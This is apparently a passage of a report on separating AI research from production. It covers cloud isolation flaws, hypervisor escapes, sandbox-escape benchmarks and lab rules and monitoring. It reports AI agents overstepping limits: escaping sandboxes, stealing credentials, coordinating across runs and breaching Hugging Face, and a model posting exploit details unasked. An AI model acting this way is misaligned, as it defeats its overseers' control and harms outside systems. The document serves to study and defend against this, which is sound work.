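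*Microsoft fixes Cosmos DB flaw after data access risk* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the exposed databases included private ones that customers had isolated from the network. Blocking every outside connection did not protect these customers, because the provider's own gateway could still reach their databases. A lab faces the same problem when hundreds of isolated sandboxes depend on one shared service that can reach each of them.

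In 2024, Wiz reported isolation failures at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, which run customers' AI models or training jobs. The researchers could run their own code without breaking in, because running customers' code was the service. The failures were in what that code could reach. At Hugging Face it could reach the identity of the underlying machine, at Replicate a queue that held other customers' requests, and at SAP internal services that trusted anything on their network. An agent in a lab's sandbox also starts with permission to run any code.

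The two NVIDIA flaws matter to labs because a container needs extra software to use a GPU, and NVIDIA's toolkit is the usual choice. A lab that gives agents GPUs through ordinary containers therefore relies on another privileged program to isolate them. The toolkit failed twice in ten months, and both times a malicious container image could take over the host machine. NVIDIA rated both flaws 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

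Entra manages logins for Microsoft's business customers. The researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that let him use a token from his own tenant to act as an administrator in almost any other. As in the Storm-0558 attack, the software accepted a valid token without checking that it belonged there. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign of abuse. That finding is only mildly reassuring, because someone reading a customer's data through the old interface would have left no trace in the customer's own logs.

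VMScape is the only entry in which the boundary of a virtual machine itself leaked. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a guest could infer the memory contents of the program running it by observing how the processor predicted the path of later instructions. On one recent AMD processor, the leak ran at 32 bytes a second. At that speed, an attacker who knows where to look could copy an encryption key in about a second, but copying the weights of a model of Beam's size would take about 500 years.

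Several research teams reported the 2026 cases, and three are in advisories from the security company Tenable. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes how an attacker could take over a user's account in a notebook service for AI developers with little action by the victim. The flaws in *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) and *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) resemble request forgery, but they use a victim's permissions instead of the service's own. Each depends on a victim opening something, so an attacker would have to reach customers one at a time.

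Tenable also found the nine Looker Studio flaws, reported them to Google in June 2025 and made them public in March 2026. The security vendor Aviatrix summarises them. Zafran Security found the flaws in Dify. *Dify flaws expose cross-tenant AI data, Zafran says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Dify supports more than a million applications. Focal Security describes another cross-customer flaw in Google Cloud, known as GatewayToHeaven.

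In eleven of the thirteen rows, the weakness that exposed other customers was in a shared service or in how it handled identities. That fits what happened at OpenAI, where agents spread mainly through a package store. The pattern is probably real, but the proportion is unreliable. Anyone with a cloud account can test a dashboard, while attacking a hypervisor takes rare skills, so researchers would find more flaws in dashboards even if both were equally weak. Most of these findings also come from companies that sell cloud security, which have a reason to look for flaws that sound alarming.

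### Bounties for breaking kernels and virtual machines

Google pays researchers for attacks on the boundaries that fewer people test. By June 2023, they had sent it 42 exploits for the Linux kernel (Google, 2023), or about one a month since the programme began in 2020. Around 60 per cent used a single kernel feature for fast input and output. In the current programme, kernelCTF, Google has switched that feature off on at least one of the target systems. Removing a feature that a workload doesn't need can evidently prevent many attacks, including ones nobody has found yet.

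The number of rewards is a poor measure of the number of flaws. For one target, Google rewarded only the first successful exploit for each kernel version, so the total partly reflects how often Google updated the target. The programme also accepts exploits for flaws already public. Still, the steady supply of working exploits supports the usual advice against relying on a shared kernel to contain hostile code.

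Publicly reported isolation failures are less common for virtual machines, and Google pays more for an escape. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports on Januscape, a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Large clouds and Amazon's Firecracker use KVM. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found Januscape and published two other KVM escapes the same year.

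In June, ITScape became the first publicly demonstrated escape from KVM on ARM processors, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*. Januscape became public on 6 July and affected Intel and AMD machines. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* notes that the flaw had been in the kernel for 16 years. Kim's *Zapscape* describes a third flaw, which affected kernels from July 2020 until developers fixed it on 21 July 2026. Kim expects more such flaws, so he recommends that operators prepare to patch hypervisors regularly.

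Januscape and Zapscape both require a host that allows nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). The attacker also needs administrator rights inside the guest, which cloud customers normally have, as do many agents. A lab that doesn't need nested virtualization can avoid both flaws by turning it off.

UW–Madison knew of no attacks using Januscape when it published its warning, but code demonstrating the flaw was already public. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports that this code could crash a host from inside a guest. It announced protective measures for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, five days after the flaw was disclosed. A lab could reasonably pause its hacking tests during a gap like that, since its agents may be able to turn a public demonstration into a working attack before staff can update every machine.

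The flaw also remained in such a heavily used program for 16 years that the absence of known escapes is weak evidence of secure isolation. For most of that time, any count of known KVM escapes would have omitted it, and anyone who discovered it could have used it.

### Models that try to escape

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a test of how well models can escape from a container. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Each of the 18 tasks puts an agent in a container with one planted weakness. Four of the weaknesses are in Kubernetes, eight are in the container software or its settings, and six are in the kernel. The agent is told to escape, but not which weakness to use. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which keeps an agent that escapes away from the real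 host. The agent succeeds if it reads a file on that virtual machine.

In the first round, each model had five attempts at every task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Many attempts cost about $1. GPT-5 escaped in 50 per cent of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 27 per cent, partly because GPT-5.2 often stopped trying. The strongest models did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour, most of which involved carelessly chosen settings. They escaped in 40 per cent of attempts at medium-difficulty tasks and never solved the hardest ones.

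Two months after publication, Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once on all 18 tasks. Its budget was 40 times as large, so a better model may not explain all of the gain. It failed 14 times, which means it escaped in about 84 per cent of attempts if it made all 90. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about twice as often. Each time Mythos Preview failed, it had crashed its own sandbox during an attack. A crash would probably alert staff in a real system, so a lab should treat a sandbox that crashes during a test as a possible escape attempt.

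The models also found four routes that the researchers had not intended. Two of these routes used default login details that the researchers had left on the outer virtual machine, which was supposed to catch escapes. Even though they were building a test of containment, the researchers made this basic mistake and found it only by reading how the models had succeeded.

These scores show how often a capable agent gets out when it is trying to and a known weakness is present. The chance of an escape in an ordinary run is smaller:

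chance of escape = chance that the sandbox has a usable weakness × chance that the agent looks for a way out × chance that it then succeeds

Models have brought the last factor close to one for known weaknesses. A lab therefore has to rely on careful settings, quick patching and the agent's behaviour. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default.

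SandboxEscapeBench leaves out escapes from virtual machines and unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test that requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones, 39 per cent of hard ones and none in the top category. Its higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are rough. The results still make it unsafe to assume that an agent can use only published flaws.

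Weaknesses are also easy to overlook. AISI spent two weeks using models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. The search found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's staff had not noticed it, even though they knew as much about this kind of risk as almost anyone.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes another test, in which Anthropic put an earlier version of the model in a sandbox that was meant to be secure and could contact only a few chosen services. A simulated user told the model to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model used a multi-step exploit to gain broad internet access and sent the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites.

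One reported escape is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the user had asked the model to escape. The posts are more worrying evidence about the model's behaviour, because they went beyond the request. The escape route was a short list of permitted services that turned out to give access to the rest of the internet, as also happened at OpenAI three months later.

### AISI's hardened network

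AISI's tests on simulated company networks show how far an AI agent can get after gaining initial access. In April 2026, the hardest published test was The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The network represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for corporate work, management and research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says nobody deliberately added a way in. The agent began on an attack machine with a network connection but no account, and had to gain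 administrator control of the research systems.

In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

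The agents succeeded partly because AISI had misconfigured a router, which let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the outer boundary would have held. They are better evidence about the defences behind it, which did not stop either model in any completed run.

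Other conditions favoured the agents. AISI had turned off the models' safety filters, and no person or AI system was watching for intruders. One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines were missing security updates from September onwards. A real research company would probably have some of these protections, but it would also have careless users and forgotten accounts, which Zero Energy lacked.

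If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is very probably above 78 per cent. That figure applies only to this network and its particular set of mistakes. One run against each of 12 different companies would be much stronger evidence of what the model could do elsewhere.

### One escape in 10,000 runs

If each run of an agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent, by the same calculation as for Reflection's 110,000 attempts. Batches of that size average one escape each, but some will have two or three and others none. With 20,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape rises to 86 per cent.

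Runs in a real lab share software and sometimes information, so the result can be very different even if the risk of a single run starts out the same.

| Assumption about the 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one escape | Average number of escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is independent | 63 per cent | 1 |
| All sandboxes use one image, which has a 1 per cent chance of a weakness that 1 per cent of agents would exploit | 1 per cent | 1 |
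| Each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and every later agent learns of it | 63 per cent | About 3,700 |

A shared image makes an escape less likely but much larger when it happens. In 99 batches out of 100 no agent escapes, and in the other about 100 escape together. A lab that has run several batches on the same image without an escape has learned less than the number of runs suggests, because it has mostly tested one image many times.

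In the last row of the table, the chance of a first escape stays the same, but thousands of other agents follow the first one out. The average is the sum, over all runs, of the chance that some agent has already found the way out by that run. This pessimistically assumes that every later agent reads the message and can use it. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents did work together to get out of their containers in July 2026 (Croxton, 2026, *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*).

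Shared notes can also make the first escape more likely, if agents combine partial discoveries. Suppose an escape takes two steps, and an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of working out each one. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and 500 such agents have about a 5 per cent chance of producing an escape. If the agents instead run one after another and leave notes, then once one works out the first step, all the later ones need only the second. The chance of an escape within 500 runs is then about 96 per cent.

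How much a note helps depends on the model. When Marchand and colleagues gave some agents a hint naming the planted weakness, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5 gained little once it had used more than 100,000 tokens. The notes don't have to come from the same model, or even the same test. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in. Rebuilding every sandbox and shared service between runs removes this advantage, and is probably cheaper than making each sandbox a hundred times harder to escape.

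A second layer of isolation adds less protection if it tends to fail along with the first. The next table keeps the first layer's failure rate at 1 in 10,000 per run and varies how often the second fails when the first does.

| How often the second layer fails once the first has failed | Chance that both fail in one run | Chance of at least one full escape in 10,000 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
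| 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 per cent |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 per cent |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 per cent |
| Always | 1 in 10,000 | 63 per cent |

People who multiply the failure rates of two layers are assuming that the layers fail independently (the top row), which is hard to achieve against an intelligent attacker. An agent skilled enough to break a container is more likely than the average agent to break the virtual machine around it. In 2026 Kim published flaws that an attacker could use against both layers. Januscape and Zapscape require administrator rights inside a guest, and another flaw he discovered that year could provide them. A lab that is slow to update Linux may also leave both layers open at once, because the guest and the host often run the same kernel.

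A lab can estimate the second layer's failure rate directly by giving testers control of the first layer and counting how often they get through the second. AISI's router error had roughly that effect because it let the agents skip the outer machines. The defences behind those machines failed in all 23 completed runs by the two newer models (bottom row of the table).

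## What do labs now require, and what do outside standards ask?

OpenAI was already following several of the rules that labs announced after the incidents of July 2026. In June 2024, it described how it secured its training clusters, and the omissions from that description help explain why its agents got out two years later.

### OpenAI's clusters in 2024

The clusters ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Kubernetes managed the workloads. Staff logged in through Microsoft Entra. Kubernetes roles limited what each workload could do, and admission rules restricted containers' privileges and network access, in addition to the approved list of outside destinations.

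Researchers requested access through an internal service called AccessManager. When they searched for a resource, GPT-4 suggested a role that would grant access to it, and the people responsible for the resource approved or refused the request. OpenAI hoped the suggestions would steer staff away from roles with more permissions than they needed.

OpenAI also limited who could start the automated pipelines that build and deploy its infrastructure, because those pipelines can read secrets. This limit did not stop the agents on 19 July 2026, when they took pipeline tokens from the disk of a machine they had compromised and read 956 secrets at about the same time.

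An outside consultancy and an internal team had both tested the research environment by attacking it, but OpenAI did not report the results. It also said research sometimes required exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate.

The main weakness was the threat model, because OpenAI discussed protecting weights and research secrets from theft but not a model attacking the cluster from inside. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* summarises six measures, including network and tenant isolation, that the company had proposed a month earlier, also to protect the weights. A package store that every workload can reach looks fairly harmless if the worry is an employee copying hundreds of gigabytes, but it looks much worse if a workload may attack it.

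A lab that now blocks outgoing traffic by default is adopting a rule OpenAI already had when its agents got online. The newer rules on shared services and independent layers are more relevant to how the agents got access.

### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all research cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. It announced stricter rules on 18 August and added detail in its technical report eight days later.

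High-risk or untrusted code written by a model must now run in a sandbox based on virtual machines. The same isolation applies to software that a model's output could compromise, such as a program that reads the model's answers. Amazon's team, by contrast, treated its graders as trusted.

OpenAI does not allow high-risk workloads any direct or indirect route to the internet, except through a service that supplies cached pages for particular tasks. Other research workloads can get live pages from the same service if OpenAI approves their case. In May, agents used the old web cache to write to Hugging Face. How well the new service prevents this depends largely on whether it fetches pages on request or supplies only pages it has already stored.

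The sandbox and the cluster have independent network controls, and other controls are supposed to stop a workload or a compromised service from opening new routes. Agents opened such routes with load balancers on 19 July. Approved connections pass through systems that look for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. OpenAI says it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and is isolating, restricting or replacing those that risky workloads can still reach.

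The technical report lists all of this under "Changes made", but describes much of it as unfinished. OpenAI "is narrowing or removing" outgoing access. It "is developing" tools that use its own models to test its defences, and its existing security teams have so far carried out only initial assessments of that kind. As of 18 August, the company had "started implementing" its requirements, and a significant number of workloads were still paused until staff could move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. It was therefore enforcing the rules partly by keeping non-compliant workloads paused, which is inconvenient but more secure than letting them run during the move.

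The Hugging Face break-in was only one reason for the new rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also determined on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pause development at that point. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pause shows that a voluntary rule can have real effects. But OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and in August it said it would add the new safeguards to it.

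### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement covers every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

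OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Under the rule, responders no longer need to establish that a test is dangerous before they stop it. With a 30-minute deadline, the tests on 19 July would have stopped by 12:33, about five hours before responders began stopping them and before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, the alert that day came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI describes the deadline only for alerts from its model-monitoring system.

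The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when responders knew what the agents were doing and let the test continue. Another team could also let a hacking test continue if it decided that suspicious activity was a false alarm. In late August, OpenAI was still writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs. The list would make such a decision harder to defend. OpenAI was also developing tools to halt all tests of one type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

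OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. But OpenAI made this estimate already knowing what had happened. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Anthropic's rules for itself and its testers

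Anthropic began tightening its security in early April, before the incidents. It set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, retired some shared internal services, and now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. The identity requirement addresses a weakness in software such as PyTorch and Ray, which has traditionally trusted anything on its network.

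After July, Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation. It also built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags a command, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This can stop an agent much faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because nobody has to make a decision first. But a false alarm ends a legitimate test, and false alarms are a particular risk when the task is to hack something.

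Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. As of 31 August, Anthropic was still fixing these misconfigurations and building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Some high-risk training tasks remained paused until staff could review them or finish an updated classifier.

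Because its own incidents took place at a contractor, Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Hacking tests should run in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model's programming interface (API). Testers should verify this before every evaluation and keep the API keys outside the sandbox. The attack on Claude Cowork showed why control over keys matters, because it relied on the attacker's own key.

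Testers should confirm that each challenge has a solution and tell the agent its targets, permitted actions and network limits. Anthropic wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a statement that the agent has no internet access becomes false, as it did at Irregular. During the test, a monitor that has been given these limits should check the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent exceeds the limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

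If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that acts outside the test's limits. The rules do not apply to customers who use Anthropic's models with the normal safeguards.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and resumed outside hacking tests only with them in place. It can refuse to give unreleased models to a tester that won't comply, which gives it some power to enforce the practices even though no law requires them. But the published practices do not include an inspection by Anthropic. After what happened at Irregular, a log of connection attempts from every machine in the exercise is better evidence than a tester's promise to check.

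### Three sets of rules compared

AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access, now requires staff to justify doing so. The table shows the position each organisation described in August 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where risky code runs | Virtual machines required, move under way | High-risk hacking tests moved to stronger isolation | Virtual machines, as before |
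| Internet access | Cached pages only for high-risk work, being rolled out | Blocked by default | Allowed only with a justification; finer controls for hacking tests being built |
| Shared services | Potentially vulnerable ones removed, others being restricted or replaced | Some retired | Not disclosed |
| Standing access | Reduced | Reduced | Not disclosed |
| Live monitoring | Required for training and tests with tools, from Sol upwards | In place for hacking tests and higher-risk training | Being introduced |
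| Who stops a suspicious run | Staff, within 30 minutes of a critical alert; automatic stop in development | The classifier, at once | Planned system will flag or block actions |
| Attacks on its own defences | By staff, with automated tools in development | By its own unreleased models | Not disclosed |
| Tasks with no solution | Tries to fix them, but cannot catch all | Testers must confirm a solution exists | Extra checks being added |

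Nearly everything in the table comes from the organisations' own statements. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its main findings about the incident, but confirming how agents got out doesn't show that the new barriers work. Anthropic and AISI each said they planned an independent review of their incidents with METR. These reviews could explain the agents' behaviour without establishing whether, for example, Anthropic's clusters block all outgoing traffic.

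The "in development" entries are probably accurate, because a company has little reason to claim falsely that a measure is unfinished. The word "reduced" is the least informative, because none of the organisations says how many accounts had standing access before or after the reduction.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese labs

Other labs have focused more on preventing theft. In their 2025 safety frameworks, Google, Meta and xAI promised to protect the weights of dangerous models. Google tied its protection to security levels devised by RAND, and xAI aimed to stop theft by motivated attackers without government backing. None of these frameworks has rules as specific as OpenAI's on where an agent's code must run or which shared services it may use.

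Meta attributed its own incident to a tester's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but its explanation does not cover how it will check its next tester's network. Among Chinese labs, Alibaba described its ROME agent's behaviour in detail, but in a research paper rather than in company rules. A lab that publishes no rules may still have some, since some companies keep security arrangements private to avoid helping attackers, but nobody outside can hold the lab to them.

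### RAND's five levels

The best-known outside scale is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes the attacker a lab should withstand at each level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
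| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and setting up a programme against insider threats. For SL5, the top security level, they suggest physical limits on how fast data can leave and completely isolated networks for training and research. They thought that no lab could reach SL5 soon and that any attempt would need help from governments. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on turning that level into detailed requirements.

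RAND has no power over labs, so its security levels bind a company only if the company adopts them. They are also a poor measure of how well a lab separates research from production, because they concern the theft of model weights. A lab could protect its weights even from intelligence services and still let an agent attack an outside website.

Cheap AI agents have also made the resource estimates out of date. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened network cost $168, well within the budget for SL1. That network had no active defenders, so this doesn't prove that an amateur could steal from a real lab. But it is no longer safe to assume that getting through a company's internal defences takes ten skilled people several months. A lab that planned for SL3 in 2024 should check whether its internal defences still hold against an attacker with the same money and thousands of agents.

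### The EU's law and its code

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Providers of the most powerful models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach it up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

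The Act doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, each company should state which attackers it aims to resist, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Companies should also encrypt unreleased weights, record where they keep them, limit who and what can access them, and have external parties test their security.

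The code is more up to date than RAND's levels in that it counts models among the insiders. Under the code, companies should protect against models copying out their own weights or sabotaging the companies' systems. One suggested measure is to run models in sandboxes such as virtual machines. Companies should also run background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its security is adequate. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal, so the code doesn't strictly require virtual machines.

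It is less clear how the Act applies to models that a company never offers to anyone, such as the OpenAI model that did most of the hacking in July 2026. The Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, so a lab might argue that it doesn't cover such a model. But a research prototype without safeguards needs isolation more than a released product does.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The US government uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, whose data centres other labs use.

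The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they also agreed to outside assessments and to reviews by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

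The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. The companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

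Each company will write its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a lab complies even if those standards are weak. The published commitments do not specify sandboxes, network controls or credentials. An auditor with enough access could still check many of the labs' claims about themselves, for instance by trying to reach the internet from a high-risk sandbox or counting the accounts with standing access to model weights.

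An audit should also examine how staff apply the rules when they are in a hurry. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives had called for faster testing of models.

The US government also has a framework for evaluating AI models. The White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies in August but decided not to publish it, so small labs without access can't build their test environments to meet it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism that this could give the companies that had seen the framework a head start.

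### Laws that already apply

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, and Duball describes it as at an impasse. By August, some members were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. Developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A voluntary rule on sandboxes can become enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. This is useful, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

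Ordinary laws against hacking may also matter. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer-fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If a court agrees, labs would have a financial reason to isolate their agents, regardless of what they have signed.

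## What does separation cost, and what is the case against relying on it?

Separating production from research takes extra machines, because neither side can use the other's spare capacity. The best-known estimate of how many comes from Google, where a program called Borg assigns jobs to machines. Borg manages machines in groups called cells, typically of about 10,000. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, calculated that separating production jobs from the rest would take 20 to 30 per cent more machines in the median cell.

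Production services such as Gmail reserve enough capacity for rare surges in demand and leave much of it unused the rest of the time. Borg runs less urgent jobs on the unused capacity and can stop them if a service needs it back. If production services and these other jobs run in separate cells, the production services still need enough machines for their surges, and the other jobs need machines of their own.

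The figure comes from a simulation in which Verma and colleagues took a snapshot of the jobs in 15 cells on 1 October 2014 and removed simulated machines until the jobs no longer fitted. They did this with all the jobs together and again with production jobs in a cell of their own. Finer divisions would have needed even more machines, with private cells for the heaviest users taking 20 to 150 per cent more. Programs on the same machine slow each other down, but processors in shared cells performed only about 3 per cent worse than those in dedicated ones.

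A lab could instead share machines and run each job in its own virtual machine. Google decided against this for the vast majority of Borg jobs because of the overhead of virtualization, though that was before microVMs such as Firecracker existed.

The 20 to 30 per cent is a rough guide at best for an AI lab. In Borg, "production" means high priority, which is not quite the same as serving users or holding their data. The estimate also predates today's GPU clusters. A pretraining run keeps its GPUs busy for weeks, leaving little spare capacity for other jobs, so running it on a separate cluster wastes little. Most of the waste at a lab would come from the GPUs that serve customers, because demand for them varies during the day. No lab appears to have published a newer estimate for GPUs.

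### GPUs that serve by day and train by night

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has described how it avoids that waste. According to its early 2025 overview, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross node expert parallelism* reproduces, DeepSeek ran its service on all available machines at the busiest times of day. At night, when fewer people used the service, it moved some machines to research and training.

Suppose a service needs 1,000 GPUs at its daily peak but only 800 on average, and research needs 1,200 on average. A lab that moves GPUs back and forth can manage with 2,000, as long as some research can wait for the quiet hours. With separate clusters, it needs 1,000 for the service and 1,200 for research, a total of 2,200, or 10 per cent more.

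Anthropic would waste $1.5 billion a year if a tenth of the computing capacity it buys from SpaceX stood idle. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for that capacity through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two data centres involved. Two companies can share a building without sharing machines, but Anthropic then depends partly on a competitor to keep their systems separate.

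A lab can move GPUs between research and production safely if it treats every arriving machine as compromised. Before admitting a machine, it must erase the disks, reinstall the operating system, reset the GPUs and issue new credentials. The software that reassigns machines is a bigger worry, because it needs some authority in both environments. An agent that took over this software might be able to move a machine it already controlled into production. It would be safer if the software could only release machines, and the receiving side's control plane wiped and admitted them.

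### Pauses, staff and monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored models use to produce their output. OpenAI says the increase varies substantially between workloads. As a share of a whole training run, the increase is smaller, because the run also uses computing to update the model's weights.

OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter boundaries, but has not said how much money they cost. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune. On 25 July, it had already stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking, along with the models derived from it. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

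For Anthropic, more of the burden was staff time. In a security drive that began in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for two to three months, the company gave up about 25 to 38 engineer-years of product work. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks after the July incidents. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to deploy live monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

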